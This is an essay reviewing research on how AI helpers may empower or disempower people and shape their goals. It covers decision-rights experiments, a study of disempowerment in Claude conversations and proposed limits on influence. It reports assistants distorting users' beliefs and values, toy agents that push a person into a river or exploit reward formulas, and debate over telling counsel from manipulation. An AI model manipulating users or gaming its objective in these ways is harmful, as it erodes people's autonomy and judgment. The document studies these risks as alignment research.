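The person being assisted also has to be able to commit herself. Another reader gave the examples of a tourist who boards a submarine and a protester who is tied to a tree, who both give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues raise a similar worry about parents, who have fewer choices of holiday once they have a child, although nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children. The same reader also pointed to the copilot that hovered and wouldn't land. Cannell answered that the game was too short,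 and that landing safely would also maximize empowerment if the pilot had limited fuel and years of life after the mission.

That answer is reasonable for a lander, because a pilot who lands safely can do more afterwards than one who runs out of fuel. It works less well for a career, because if the pupil becomes a doctor, she will probably never play in an orchestra, and looking further ahead doesn't restore that option. A helper with a long horizon would favour whichever career left her with more power in later life, which could easily be the one she didn't want.

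## Evidence from people: choosing, being controlled, and using AI assistants

Many utility-based models assume that people care about what they get, not who decides it. In Aghion and Tirole's model of a firm, for example, a boss keeps a decision only when doing so gets him better results. Economists have tested this assumption by measuring how much people will give up to make a decision themselves.

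### How much people will pay to decide

People who make their own decisions usually also get more of what they want. A pupil who chooses her own summer course probably gets one she likes better, so her willingness to pay for the choice doesn't show that she values choosing itself. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment that separates the value of choosing from the value of getting a better outcome.

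In the first part, a principal and an agent each pick one of two projects and an effort from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project will succeed. Only the person who ends up with the right to decide pays for effort. The principal starts with that right and names the lowest effort by the agent for which she would give it to him. He gets it only if the effort he has picked is at least that high.

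In one of the ten games, failure pays the principal 100 points. Success pays her 180 with her own project and 140 with the agent's. An effort of e costs 0.01e² points. If she keeps the decision and cares only about her average winnings, her best effort is 40, which gives her

100 + 0.4·80 − 16 = 116

If the agent decides and picks his own project, she pays nothing for effort and expects 100 + 0.4e. This also comes to 116 when e is 40, so she should let him decide whenever his effort is 40 or more. If she instead requires an effort of 90 before letting him decide, she treats an expected 136 from his deciding as equal to 116 from deciding herself. Deciding is therefore worth 20 points to her, or about 17% of 116.

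People may dislike risk or care about what the other person earns, so average winnings aren't a safe guide to their preferences. To account for this, in the second part of the experiment each principal puts a price on two gambles. One has the payoffs she would have faced by deciding herself, and the other has the payoffs from letting the agent decide at the lowest effort she would accept. She isn't told that the gambles come from her earlier choices, and she no longer has a decision to keep or give away. If she had cared only about payoffs in the first part, she would now give both gambles the same price.

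In the original experiment, people priced the second gamble 16.7% higher on average than the first, which means they had been giving up money to stay in charge. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment with 60 principals in Cologne, in a follow-up also called *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, and found the same pattern, with an average difference of 17.0%.

Buffat and colleagues also had pairs of people act jointly as the principal. The premium was 8.6% in pairs where both members were satisfied with how they reached decisions, and 38.7% in pairs where someone felt excluded or gave up. The second group had only nine pairs, and the experiment didn't assign pairs to conflict, so this difference can't show that conflict raised the premium. Still, people plausibly care more about who holds a decision when they feel shut out of it, as a pupil might while her father and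 her mentor argue about her future.

### Why people pay

People might pay to decide because they dislike being subject to someone else's decision or because they enjoy having power over another person. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested both motives with students in France and Japan. In one version, a computer program replaced the agent, picked its effort at random, and passed its winnings to nobody. Neither motive applies in that version, but people still priced the second gamble about 37 points higher in France and 41 points higher in Japan. Putting a person back in the agent's role did not significantly raise the premium in either country. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that people here value carrying out their own decision. Across all versions, the premium ranged from 13% to 25%, on a slightly different percentage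 scale.

A simpler test gives a much smaller figure. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, first used ten choices to find two gambles that a person liked equally. They then measured what she would pay to pick between the two herself instead of having another person pick for her. Since she liked both gambles equally, she had nothing else to gain by picking. Among 1,422 people online, the average payment was 5.0% of the expected value at stake, but this average hides a division:

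| Attitude to choosing | Share of people | Average payment, as a share of expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would not pay either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Would pay to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

The lower figure is probably a better estimate of how much people value the act of picking itself. In the older design, the premium is the difference between people's answers to two long and quite different tasks, so it would include anything else that made those answers differ. The principals in those games also had more to decide, including how hard to work.

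The two designs also point to different motives. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the other person with a coin toss, the average payment fell by half, which suggests that some people were paying to stop another person from choosing for them. Culture may also matter. Freundt and Herz (2025), in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found that the preference for choosing is widespread in nine countries but differs starkly between them. Within each country, it is stronger among people who value self-reliance and personal identity more.

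### A utility function with a term for deciding

Freundt and colleagues describe this preference with an ordinary utility function. Let U(A) be the value of the gamble, p the price of choosing, and d the value that a person places on choosing for herself. Then

value of choosing herself = U(A) + d − p

value of letting someone else choose = U(A)

She pays to choose whenever p is less than d, and d is negative for someone who would rather not choose. The experiments therefore count against models in which utility depends only on outcomes such as money, but not against expected utility itself, because a utility function can include a term for autonomy.

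A mentor who decided by adding up his pupils' utilities, including d, the reward for the act of choosing, would let most of them choose. But a pupil whose mentor has talked her into medicine still gets d if he gives her application forms for medicine and another subject and lets her pick. If a pupil's d is negative, the same mentor might do best to choose for her. A mentor who wanted to help her set her own goals would first want to know whether she was tired, indifferent or afraid of making the wrong choice.

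There is also direct evidence that d measures something narrower than self-direction. Freundt and colleagues gave people established questionnaires about how much they feel they run their own lives and how capable they think they are. The answers were unrelated to how much people would pay to choose. This is perhaps unsurprising, since choosing between two gambles doesn't require forming a new aim.

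People also value choice for others, which is closer to the mentor's position. In *Freedom counts*, a survey published in 2025, 4,902 people in ten countries compared sets of options as outside observers. An overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake, and a large majority ranked the sets by rules based on size. Pattanaik and Xu's rule of counting options is apparently not far from the way many people judge freedom, although it has some absurd implications.

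### What control does to the person controlled

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied how people respond to being controlled. In their experiment, an agent had 120 units of money and decided how many to give to a principal, who received two units for each one the agent gave up. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum gift. Most agents gave less when the principal required a minimum than they otherwise would have.

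A utility function that covers only how much money each person ends up with can't explain this. Suppose an agent would freely give 30, and the principal requires at least 10. The requirement rules out only gifts below 10, so if 30 was her best choice before, it still is. If she now gives 10, either she cares about being controlled or the requirement has changed how she feels about the principal. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust.

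Whether control benefits the principal depends on the mix of agents. Suppose that willing agents give 30 if left free and 10 if controlled, while the others give nothing if left free and 10 if controlled. Requiring 10 then makes each unwilling agent give 10 more and each willing agent give 20 less, so the principal loses money if more than a third of agents are willing. Requiring 40 would bring him more than trust could, because even willing agents give only 30 when left free. In the experiment too, the principal's earnings neither rose nor fell steadily as control became stricter.

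The effect may not be reliable. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in a note also called *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the version with a medium requirement and reported that they failed to replicate the result. Still, the original result is a useful warning to a mentor who makes practice compulsory. A pupil who used to play for three hours because she enjoyed it might now play for the required hour and stop. The experiment measures only how much the agent gives this principal on this occasion, so we can't tell from it whether the pupil would also come to care less about music.

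### Handing decisions to AI

People are reluctant to hand decisions to AI systems too, though perhaps not because they distrust AI. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let people delegate some decisions to an AI agent and others to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents outperformed them. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

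*Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a similar pattern in negotiations, where many people preferred an AI adviser to an AI delegate that would negotiate for them, even though delegating may have paid better. Those who preferred the adviser wrote about staying in control, while those who preferred the delegate wanted to save mental effort. The researchers call this a "control premium", but they proposed this interpretation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

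People may give up more than control when they delegate. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which everyday activities people would hand to AI, people value some activities for more than their results. This matters for forming goals because doing things is one of the main ways people find out what they care about. If an assistant wrote up the pupil's week on the ward, she would save an evening but might never notice which parts of the week she had nothing to say about.

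### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In these experiments, people know that they are deciding whether to delegate. In everyday use, they may hand over their judgment gradually, one question at a time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that any of three things is true:

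- Her beliefs about reality are inaccurate. An assistant might convince the pupil that musicians never find work.
- Her value judgments are not authentic to her own values. An assistant might pressure her into thinking that only useful careers are worthwhile.
- Her actions don't fit her values. She might send a medical school a personal statement that an assistant wrote and that she doesn't believe.

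A single conversation rarely reveals what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

| What the conversations contained | Share of conversations |
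| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or to distort actions | Lower, but each above 0.01% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user's value judgments had become distorted | None found |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
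| The same, in conversations about software | Below 1% |

The severe cases are rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. These cases are also concentrated in conversations about personal decisions. When users handed over decisions that depended on their values, the most common subject was personal relationships, followed by careers.

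Few of these users resemble a pupil whose mentor is secretly steering her toward medicine, since they usually asked for what they got. Some asked the assistant to judge a partner, and it called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user wanted from a relationship. Others asked for complete messages and sent them word for word. A few regretted it at once, and one typical comment was "it wasn't me". A helper that only follows instructions can therefore still make someone's choices for her.

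The figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The rates of actual harm are probably underestimates, because the study covers single conversations and someone who regrets a decision a month later may never tell the assistant. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model, and the mix of users and their willingness to confide in Claude may have changed over that time.

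A deeper problem for studying the enabling relation is that the definition compares a person's judgments with values she already has, although Sharma and colleagues think that each person must discover those values for herself. If the pupil has not yet formed the relevant values, there is nothing to compare her judgments with. The definition also covers only what happens to someone in a particular situation, not whether she becomes better or worse at choosing.

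The lowest level on the scale for value judgments describes something like an enabling mentor, an assistant that helps a user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. But the rates measure only how often conversations departed from this standard, not how often users left with a clearer aim.

### Testing assistants directly

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests assistants on six kinds of behaviour that support human agency, using language models to write the users' questions and grade the answers. Assistants available in 2025 showed low to moderate support overall, and those that did well on one behaviour did not necessarily do well on the others. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so a high overall score can hide a weakness in the behaviour that matters most to a pupil who is still forming her goals. More capable models were not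 consistently better, and neither training on human feedback nor other training to follow instructions seemed to explain the differences.

A test like this gives every assistant the same questions, so its comparisons are fairer than those based on real conversations. But it has no real users, so measuring influence requires researchers to assign people to different assistants and see what changes. Sharma and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed in their texts. Sharma and colleagues count this as a distortion of actions, since people can write something without coming to believe it.

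### Whether users approve of help that supports their autonomy

Developers train many assistants partly on people's ratings, so it matters whether people rate help more highly when it leaves them in charge. Sharma and colleagues checked this in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions.

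Where there were signs of actual harm, users gave far fewer thumbs up than average if their value judgments or actions had become distorted, often because they had noticed and regretted it. They gave more than average if they had adopted false beliefs. Approval therefore seems to reveal a loss of autonomy mainly when the user notices it. It is least useful when the assistant has changed the user's standards for judging the assistant. Carroll and colleagues identified the same weakness in objectives based on a person's final preferences.

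These ratings don't come from a controlled experiment. Each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated an assistant that asked more questions and gave fewer verdicts. Some users may also want to defer. Freundt and colleagues found that more than a quarter of people would pay to have someone else choose, and a high rating from such a person may be sincere.

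Developers often use the scores of a preference model, which predicts the answers that people would prefer, as training rewards instead of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgment, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and picked out the answers that the preference model scored highest. This selection hardly changed the share of disempowering answers. So this kind of training doesn't seem to push assistants strongly towards disempowering people, but it doesn't teach them to avoid it either.

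The grading in this test was inconsistent. Two answers with identical advice sometimes received different grades only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best", which a campaigning mentor could add just as easily.

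## Proposals that limit how a helper may influence goals

A person's approval is a poor safeguard for her independence, because a helper that changes what she wants often changes what she approves of too. Several researchers have therefore proposed directly restricting how the helper may influence her goals while it pursues an objective, such as doing useful work or making her more capable.

### Acting only on informed consent

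One proposal is a helper that does nothing unless it is confident that a person understands the consequences of an action and wants it taken. Two imaginary golems illustrate this. The suffering golem is always miserable but says it wants to go on living. Someone who cared only about reducing misery would kill it despite its preference, which someone who cared about its preferences would respect. The confused golem is just as miserable and would rather die, but it can't admit this to itself and might need years of thought to find out. Here even concern for its preferences seems to favour killing it. A helper that respected autonomy would leave both golems alive. It might talk to the confused golem about what the golem wants, but it would not set out to persuade the golem that it wants to die.

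The proposal describes a household robot that sits still until its owner has read the instruction booklet. She can then give it commands or invite it to discuss how it could help. The robot doesn't ask about her private life, even though it might learn most that way, because she agreed only to a conversation about chores.

Asking permission for every movement would be impractical, so the robot also has to infer consent from what the person it is helping would reasonably expect. If it knows that she likes cream in her coffee, it can add the cream without asking. Explicit consent isn't always enough, since people sometimes say yes under duress. The robot could require more confidence that she consents when a decision is more important, which would often mean asking her.

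These rules would forbid most of what a campaigning mentor does, such as hiding the conservatoire's application form, because his pupil never agreed to it. An enabling mentor could warn the pupil that a week with an orchestra might change what she wants, and arrange it only if she agreed. But if L. A. Paul is right that some experiences can't be understood in advance, her consent will be least informed when the experience matters most to her goals. She can still accept the risk of being changed, and that is probably enough consent for a single week.

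The proposal has several acknowledged difficulties. The robot has to infer a person's beliefs to know whether she is informed, and her wants to know whether she consents. It therefore faces the same problem as an assistant that has to infer the preferences of people who aren't fully rational. A robot that always waited for informed consent could not change a baby's nappy. Many actions also affect people who never agreed to them, and it is unclear whose consent the robot needs when an action affects everyone.

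It is also hard to say which consequences someone has to understand before consenting. Any walk to the shops will slightly change the weather, but nobody needs to consent to that. A robot that walked in exactly the way that would cause a series of hurricanes and an economic collapse, however, would need separate permission. Likewise, a mentor can't get consent for every remark that might affect his pupil's career, but he would need it for a remark he picks for that effect.

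### Comparing the pupil with what she would have become

Max Harms suggested a formula in 2024 for AI systems that are meant to accept correction from the people they serve. As Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, notes, Harms could not formally distinguish good counsel from manipulation, so as a stopgap he penalized both. The helper maximizes

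(how much more power she has than if the helper did nothing) × (how similar her values are to what they would then have been)

The similarity is 1 if her values are the same in both cases and falls towards 0 as they become more different. Her power is how much better things go, by her own values, when she acts on those values than when she acts on values picked at random.

Suppose interview coaching would add 10 units to the pupil's power without changing what she wants. A week with an orchestra would add 12 units but also draw her towards music, which lowers the similarity to 0.8. The week scores 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 and the coaching scores 10, so the mentor chooses the coaching. Harms calls this feature of the formula regrettable, as it could discourage a helper even from discussing the history of philosophy.

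The formula also discourages the mentor from protecting his pupil against other people's influence. If her father would talk her into medicine when her mentor did nothing, a mentor who taught her to resist him would move her away from the baseline and lower his own score. In the extreme, the mentor might have to pressure her himself if something else he did had weakened her father's influence. Harms accepts this criticism. He suggests comparing her values with what they would be if the helper paused briefly, which would let the mentor help her stand up to her father. But the baseline would then shift as her values changed, so a long series of small pushes might never take her far from it.

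Harms has since warned of a critical flaw in how the formula measures power. Suppose the career she likes is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 0. She gets 10 by acting on her own taste and an average of 5 by acting on a taste picked at random, so her power is 5. If the mentor made the other career so miserable that it was worth −90, acting on a random taste would get her an average of −40. Her power would then rise to 50, so the formula would reward the mentor for making her mistakes much worse.

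### Giving the helper no reason to change her

A helper can avoid trying to change someone without trying to keep her the same. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use this distinction in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Their examples include a person's political beliefs, and a pupil's tastes seem to fit too.

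An agent has an incentive to control her tastes if its actions affect her tastes and her tastes affect its score. Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive by ignoring the first of these links when they calculate the score, although the link still exists in reality. For each action a, the agent's score is, up to a constant,

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z is the delicate state, ā is some default action, and Z_ā is how the delicate state would have developed after the default action. An ordinary agent would instead maximize U(a, Z_a), which gives it credit for every useful change it makes to Z.

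In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path brings 10, but a person is standing on the short path next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates as though the person will stay put whatever it does. It therefore sees no benefit in pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

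This solves the problem with Kreps's formula for valuing menus, under which the mentor scored higher by brainwashing the pupil into liking medicine and letting her conservatoire place go. With her tastes as the delicate state, he calculates as though she is still equally likely to prefer either career. If a career she likes is again worth 10 and holding the place costs 1, brainwashing her and letting the place go scores only 5, while keeping both careers open scores 9, so he keeps both open. If an aunt then takes her to a concert and she settles on music, he can stop paying to keep medicine available, which he could not do if he had to use the original odds for ever.

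However, the method also removes the mentor's reason to enable her. Suppose she has to apply for one of two careers and has no idea which she would like, so she will choose well half the time. Trying both first would let her choose well every time. Even after subtracting 1 for the trial itself, this raises the expected value from 5 to 9. If what she thinks she wants is delicate, the mentor calculates as though the trial will leave her as undecided as before. He scores it at 4, which is less than the 5 expected without it, so he doesn't arrange it.

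A week with an orchestra could easily both reveal a taste the mentee already has and give her the chance to develop a new one. If a designer treated her tastes as delicate but not her knowledge of the two jobs, the mentor would arrange a trial to reveal an existing taste, but he would still gain nothing from giving her the chance to develop a new one.

The designer also has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest predicting how the delicate state would develop under a policy the designer trusts, applying a rule for how it usually develops, or keeping it as it is now. Experiments alone generally can't identify the required effects beyond a single step, so the designer also needs a simulation or further assumptions.

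Even then, the helper is safe only if its accidental influence is harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. In their simulation, recommendation systems picked articles for users, who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Removing the systems' incentive to influence users slowed the drift in their preferences without much loss of accuracy, but preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Similarly, a mentor who has spent his life in hospitals will mostly tell hospital stories, and he could draw a pupil into medicine without wanting to.

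### Scoring agency separately

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a helper that serves people's intentions will tend to reshape them. They propose giving the helper a separate objective of preserving people's agency, which they define as having good goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them. They relate this to Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, according to which well-being depends on people's real opportunities as well as what they achieve.

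Let f be the value of one of these goals to a person, taking into account both how good it is for her and how able she is to achieve it. The helper picks the action that maximizes

task reward + w₁·f(goal 1) + w₂·f(goal 2) + …

with each f measured after the action. The weight w is 1 if the goal is worth at least as much as before and some other number, ζ, if it is worth less. Mitelut and colleagues add ζ because otherwise a large gain in one goal could justify destroying another.

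As written, the formula doesn't prevent this. Suppose medicine and music are each worth 5 to the pupil, for a total of 10, and her mentor can raise medicine to 12 by closing off music. The new total is 12 + ζ·0 = 12, whatever ζ is, so he closes off music. ζ multiplies what is left of a goal, so it has no effect when nothing is left. Subtracting a multiple of what she lost fixes the problem. If the multiple is 2, closing off music scores 12 − 2·5 = 2, which is less than 10, so he leaves both careers open.

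If the two objectives are added together, enough task reward can still outweigh her agency unless the penalty is very large. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi instead gives a helper five objectives in strict order of priority, with task reward last. With this ordering, no improvement in exam results could justify an act that did worse on a higher objective. The higher objectives include deference and truthfulness, but none of the five is specifically about how someone comes to have her goals.

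Mitelut and colleagues support their case with simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses between four options with the same average reward. When the value the person placed on each option changed at random, all four mostly stayed in use over 10,000 choices. The researchers then added an assistant that recommended whichever option it estimated the person valued most, which slightly raised that option's value. The assistant's influence was one two-hundredth as strong as the random changes, but eventually the person was likely to choose only one option. Random changes tend to cancel out, whereas the assistant kept raising the value of the option that already seemed to be valued most. A mentor who talks a little more each week about whichever career his pupil currently prefers could have the same effect. However, the simulations assume that recommendations change values, so they can't show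 how strongly real recommendations do.

Preserving agency in this sense is different from letting someone choose her own goals. In a footnote, Mitelut and colleagues suggest that safe AI systems that picked people's goals for them might promote well-being better than systems that pursued the goals people intended. They also want AI systems to judge the effects on agency, because people can feel in control when they aren't. That is a real problem, but their solution relies on the helper to judge its own influence, as if the campaigning mentor were asked whether his pupil is still free.

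### Whether counsel differs from manipulation

These proposals either treat all influence on a person's values alike or need someone to say which influence is acceptable. Byrnes doubts that there is any principled line between good counsel and manipulation, because everything people want has earlier causes in their biology and circumstances. We ordinarily treat a person's will as the start of a causal chain. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will instead of hers. An AI that understood people very well might find no point in the chain where a person's own will begins.

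Byrnes also thinks that choosing between the words "counsel" and "manipulation" partly expresses whether we approve of the influence. People who are good at changing what others want usually believe they are inspiring them. An AI with a rule against manipulation could similarly class everything it did as helpful advice while gradually moving people towards its own goal.

He then looks for a better definition and finds a problem with each one he considers. Penalizing changes in what a person wants doesn't work well, because even true information can change that. A comparison with what that person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions seems more promising to him, but he is unsure that such reflection has a definite result and doesn't know how to train an AI to aim for it.

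The most natural proposal is a helper that gives a person relevant information, leaves the rest to her, and doesn't care what she ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this matches our intuitions quite well, but that such a helper would make a bad teacher. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and plans how to correct the confusion. That means trying to influence what the student believes, and beliefs and desires are hard to separate. Byrnes wants AI systems to explain surprising and important discoveries to people, which he thinks they can't do if they don't care whether anyone understands.

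Byrnes offers his conclusion as a guess, and he is mainly concerned with future AI whose motivations resemble those of the human brain. The argument about free will seems the weakest part. One reader points out that we can describe deception without mentioning free will, as one agent giving another false beliefs that she acts on in a way that serves the deceiver. This description covers a mentor who says that musicians never find work, but not one who tells only the truth and chooses which truths to tell, the case that makes the argument about teaching so difficult.

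### Caring about understanding but not the conclusion

Another reader suggests a helper that tries to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments but doesn't try to influence what they conclude. If someone understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the helper would not try to persuade them despite the prejudice.

This answers much of Byrnes's objection, at least for mentoring. The mentor can care a great deal whether his pupil understands what night shifts are like and how few cellists get permanent jobs, and rephrase his explanation until she does, without caring which career she picks. He would still need a way to decide what to explain, and he could steer her choice by explaining only the drawbacks of music. Caring only about understanding is harder with the discoveries that worry Byrnes, because a wrong conclusion could be disastrous and the helper has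 good reason to care which conclusion is reached.

Harms defends his proposal by distinguishing a person's basic values from their plans. He doesn't object to an AI telling him the shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there but not what he values. He does object to an AI telling him harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs in order to change how much he cares about pigs. Byrnes accepted that his original criticism might have been overstated, but he still doesn't know how to give an AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

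The distinction works well for practical advice to the pupil. When her mentor tells her that auditions are in January, he changes her plans without changing her values. But some of her basic values are still forming, so a rule that stopped an AI from making Harms care more about pigs could also stop a mentor from taking her to hear a cello.

### Minds whose parts leave each other's goals alone

In a reply to Byrnes, John Wentworth argues that a general idea of non-manipulation probably does exist, because any intelligent mind would need one. A mind solves a hard problem by dividing it into smaller problems and giving each to a different part of itself. A part could often do better on its own problem by taking over another part and making it help, but if the parts kept doing this, the mind could never finish anything complicated. So capable minds must have some way to stop their parts from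 overwriting one another's goals, and a helper might be able to avoid overwriting people's goals in the same way.

Byrnes replied that human minds don't have such separate parts. Someone who has to dry a sweater before going out focuses on the sweater but keeps the aim of looking nice in the back of her mind, so she doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer. Wentworth answered that people often do get absorbed in a small task and forget what it was for. Another reader thinks the argument works even if a mind does one thing at a time. Someone who needs to buy food may tie a string around her finger to remind herself, but she won't consider making herself vomit so that she will be hungrier and buy more. On this view, we need to explain why she readily plans around her own memory but never considers some other ways of influencing herself.

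Wentworth concedes that his argument doesn't reveal what the general idea of non-manipulation is. The argument may also be less relevant to mentoring than to obedience, because the parts of a mind already have goals, which come from a larger goal they all serve. A rule against overwriting existing goals would protect a pupil who had decided on music, but it wouldn't apply to one who has yet to form a goal.

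### Clear cases, consent and later selves

Some readers think that Byrnes asks for too much precision. One argues that there are clear cases, and that people can consent to influence that would otherwise be manipulation, as they do with therapists and life coaches. Another reader replies that a fair number of people who agreed to therapy or coaching later felt manipulated by the therapist or coach. People who agree to see a therapist are predicting that the changes will be good, but they aren't permitting everything the therapist might do.

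A person could also tell her helper to warn her about anything she might consider manipulative. An honest campaigning mentor would then have to say, "I love medicine, so I keep telling you how wonderful it is," and she could ask him to stop. But a clever enough helper could steer her away from asking for warnings, or choose methods that sound harmless even when described honestly. The request probably works better with a human mentor, who has fewer ways to avoid it.

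Another proposal, which one reader attributes to the research group ARC Theory, is to judge each action by the views of all the future selves that the person might become under the helper's various options. A contented doctor who was once brainwashed would have a say, but so would all the selves who were never brainwashed, and most of them would presumably object. Unlike the ParetoUD rule of Carroll and colleagues, this doesn't give every self a veto. Suppose an AI can show someone experiences that would make her care more about cats or more about dogs. If the two kinds of experience are equally powerful, her future selves' views balance out and the AI has little room to push her either way. If only one side has a powerful experience, the answer depends on how much weight goes to the selves who never had it. The same would apply to a pupil whose school could arrange a week with an orchestra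 but not a week on a hospital ward.

### Whether leaving someone alone comes before helping her

Limits on influence can also conflict with the duty to help. The philosopher Michael Smith thinks a good agent knows the world and achieves what she wants in it. From this he derives two basic moral duties: not to interfere with people's use of their rational capacities, and to help make sure they have those capacities. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, accepts this theory for the sake of argument and asks which duty takes priority when they conflict. For example, Davis would understand the world better if he learned econometrics, but he strongly prefers not to spend a summer studying it.

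Davis argues for a presumption against interfering. If his friends enrolled him in a summer course without his consent, he would resent it and learn little. Even a bad decision, once made, becomes part of a person's outlook, and they begin to form other plans and desires around it. Davis imagines someone who irrationally chooses a career that doesn't suit him, then decides to train for it and move to another part of the country. The more of his life he builds around the choice, the stronger the case for respecting it. But the presumption can give way if the choice conflicts with enough of the person's other aims, as some kinds of drug use might.

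A mentor who thought his pupil was unsuited to music could follow this advice by arguing with her freely the day after she announced that she wanted to be a cellist, and much more cautiously after a year of daily practice. But the advice protects commitments according to how well they fit together, regardless of how she acquired them. A mentor campaigning for medicine could get her to build her plans around it as early as possible, then invoke the presumption against anyone who questioned them.

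Davis also defends a stronger view, that not interfering is always required and helping only sometimes. He argues that anyone can avoid interfering with everybody by doing nothing, whereas nobody can help everyone who needs it. Some philosophers deny that people can avoid interfering with one another, and others would let even the state coerce people to protect their rational capacities. A mentor's silence certainly influences his pupil, although Davis might not count it as interference. But Davis allows that helping can be required when someone has promised to do it. A mentor has made something like that promise, so he can't meet his obligations by saying nothing.

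The duties that come with a role may therefore be a better guide than a general ranking of non-interference and help. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that, instead of trying to satisfy preferences, AI systems follow norms that suit their social roles and that the people affected could agree on. A school could similarly require its mentors to pass on every application form, disclose which career they would prefer for a pupil, and arrange a trial of any career she is seriously considering. The school could enforce these rules without defining manipulation. They would catch the mentor who forgets to pass on the conservatoire's form, but not one who follows every rule and still looks bored whenever the pupil mentions the cello.

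## Models in which an agent forms its own goals

A model that explains mentoring has to include how a pupil comes to have a goal, although a school can set rules for its mentors without knowing this. Roboticists, economists and philosophers have proposed models of how agents form goals, mostly for purposes other than explaining mentoring. These models differ in what a helper could do and in what stays fixed while the agent's goals change.

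### Machines that choose what to practise

Children spend much of their time on problems they set themselves, such as seeing how high they can build a tower. Some computer scientists want machines to learn the same way. They call an agent autotelic (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") if it generates its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair (z, R). Here z is a compact description, such as "a tower of three blocks", and R is a function that scores progress towards it. The agent repeats a loop:

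- It looks at its surroundings and picks a goal.
- It acts on a policy that takes the goal as an input, so the same policy can pursue many goals.
- It uses R to score what happened.
- It updates the policy and, in the more advanced systems, the rule for picking goals and the goals themselves.

Many of these agents pick goals by learning progress, meaning how fast they are improving. One system scores each kind of goal as (1 − success rate) × recent change in success rate. Suppose a robot's success rate has risen from 90% to 91% for towers of two blocks and from 30% to 50% for towers of three, but has stayed at 0% for towers of five. The scores are 0.0009, 0.1 and 0, so the robot practises towers of three. A pupil who followed this rule might study chemistry because she was improving at it fastest, even if it bored her.

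Engineers wrote that rule. In most of the systems that Colas and colleagues review, engineers also supplied the descriptions of goals and the functions that score them. Agents that learn their own descriptions usually do so within one kind of data, such as camera images. An agent called IMAGINE goes further by recombining parts of sentences to describe goals it has never encountered, but it learned the language from a social partner.

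Colas and colleagues also connect these agents to empowerment, through the information that goals and results share:

I = H(goals) − H(goals, once the results are known)

where H is uncertainty in bits. An agent that picks evenly among eight goals, and always ends up in a state that reveals which one it picked, scores 3 − 0 = 3 bits. Such an agent forms and drops goals all day while maximizing a quantity that never changes.

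### A caregiver who suggests goals

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) calls an autotelic agent, one that generates its own goals, "teachable" if people can influence how it does so by giving demonstrations, instructions or feedback. A mentor needs a pupil like this. However, *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) points out that researchers have generally modelled autotelic agents in isolation, and that most agents that follow spoken instructions don't set their own goals.

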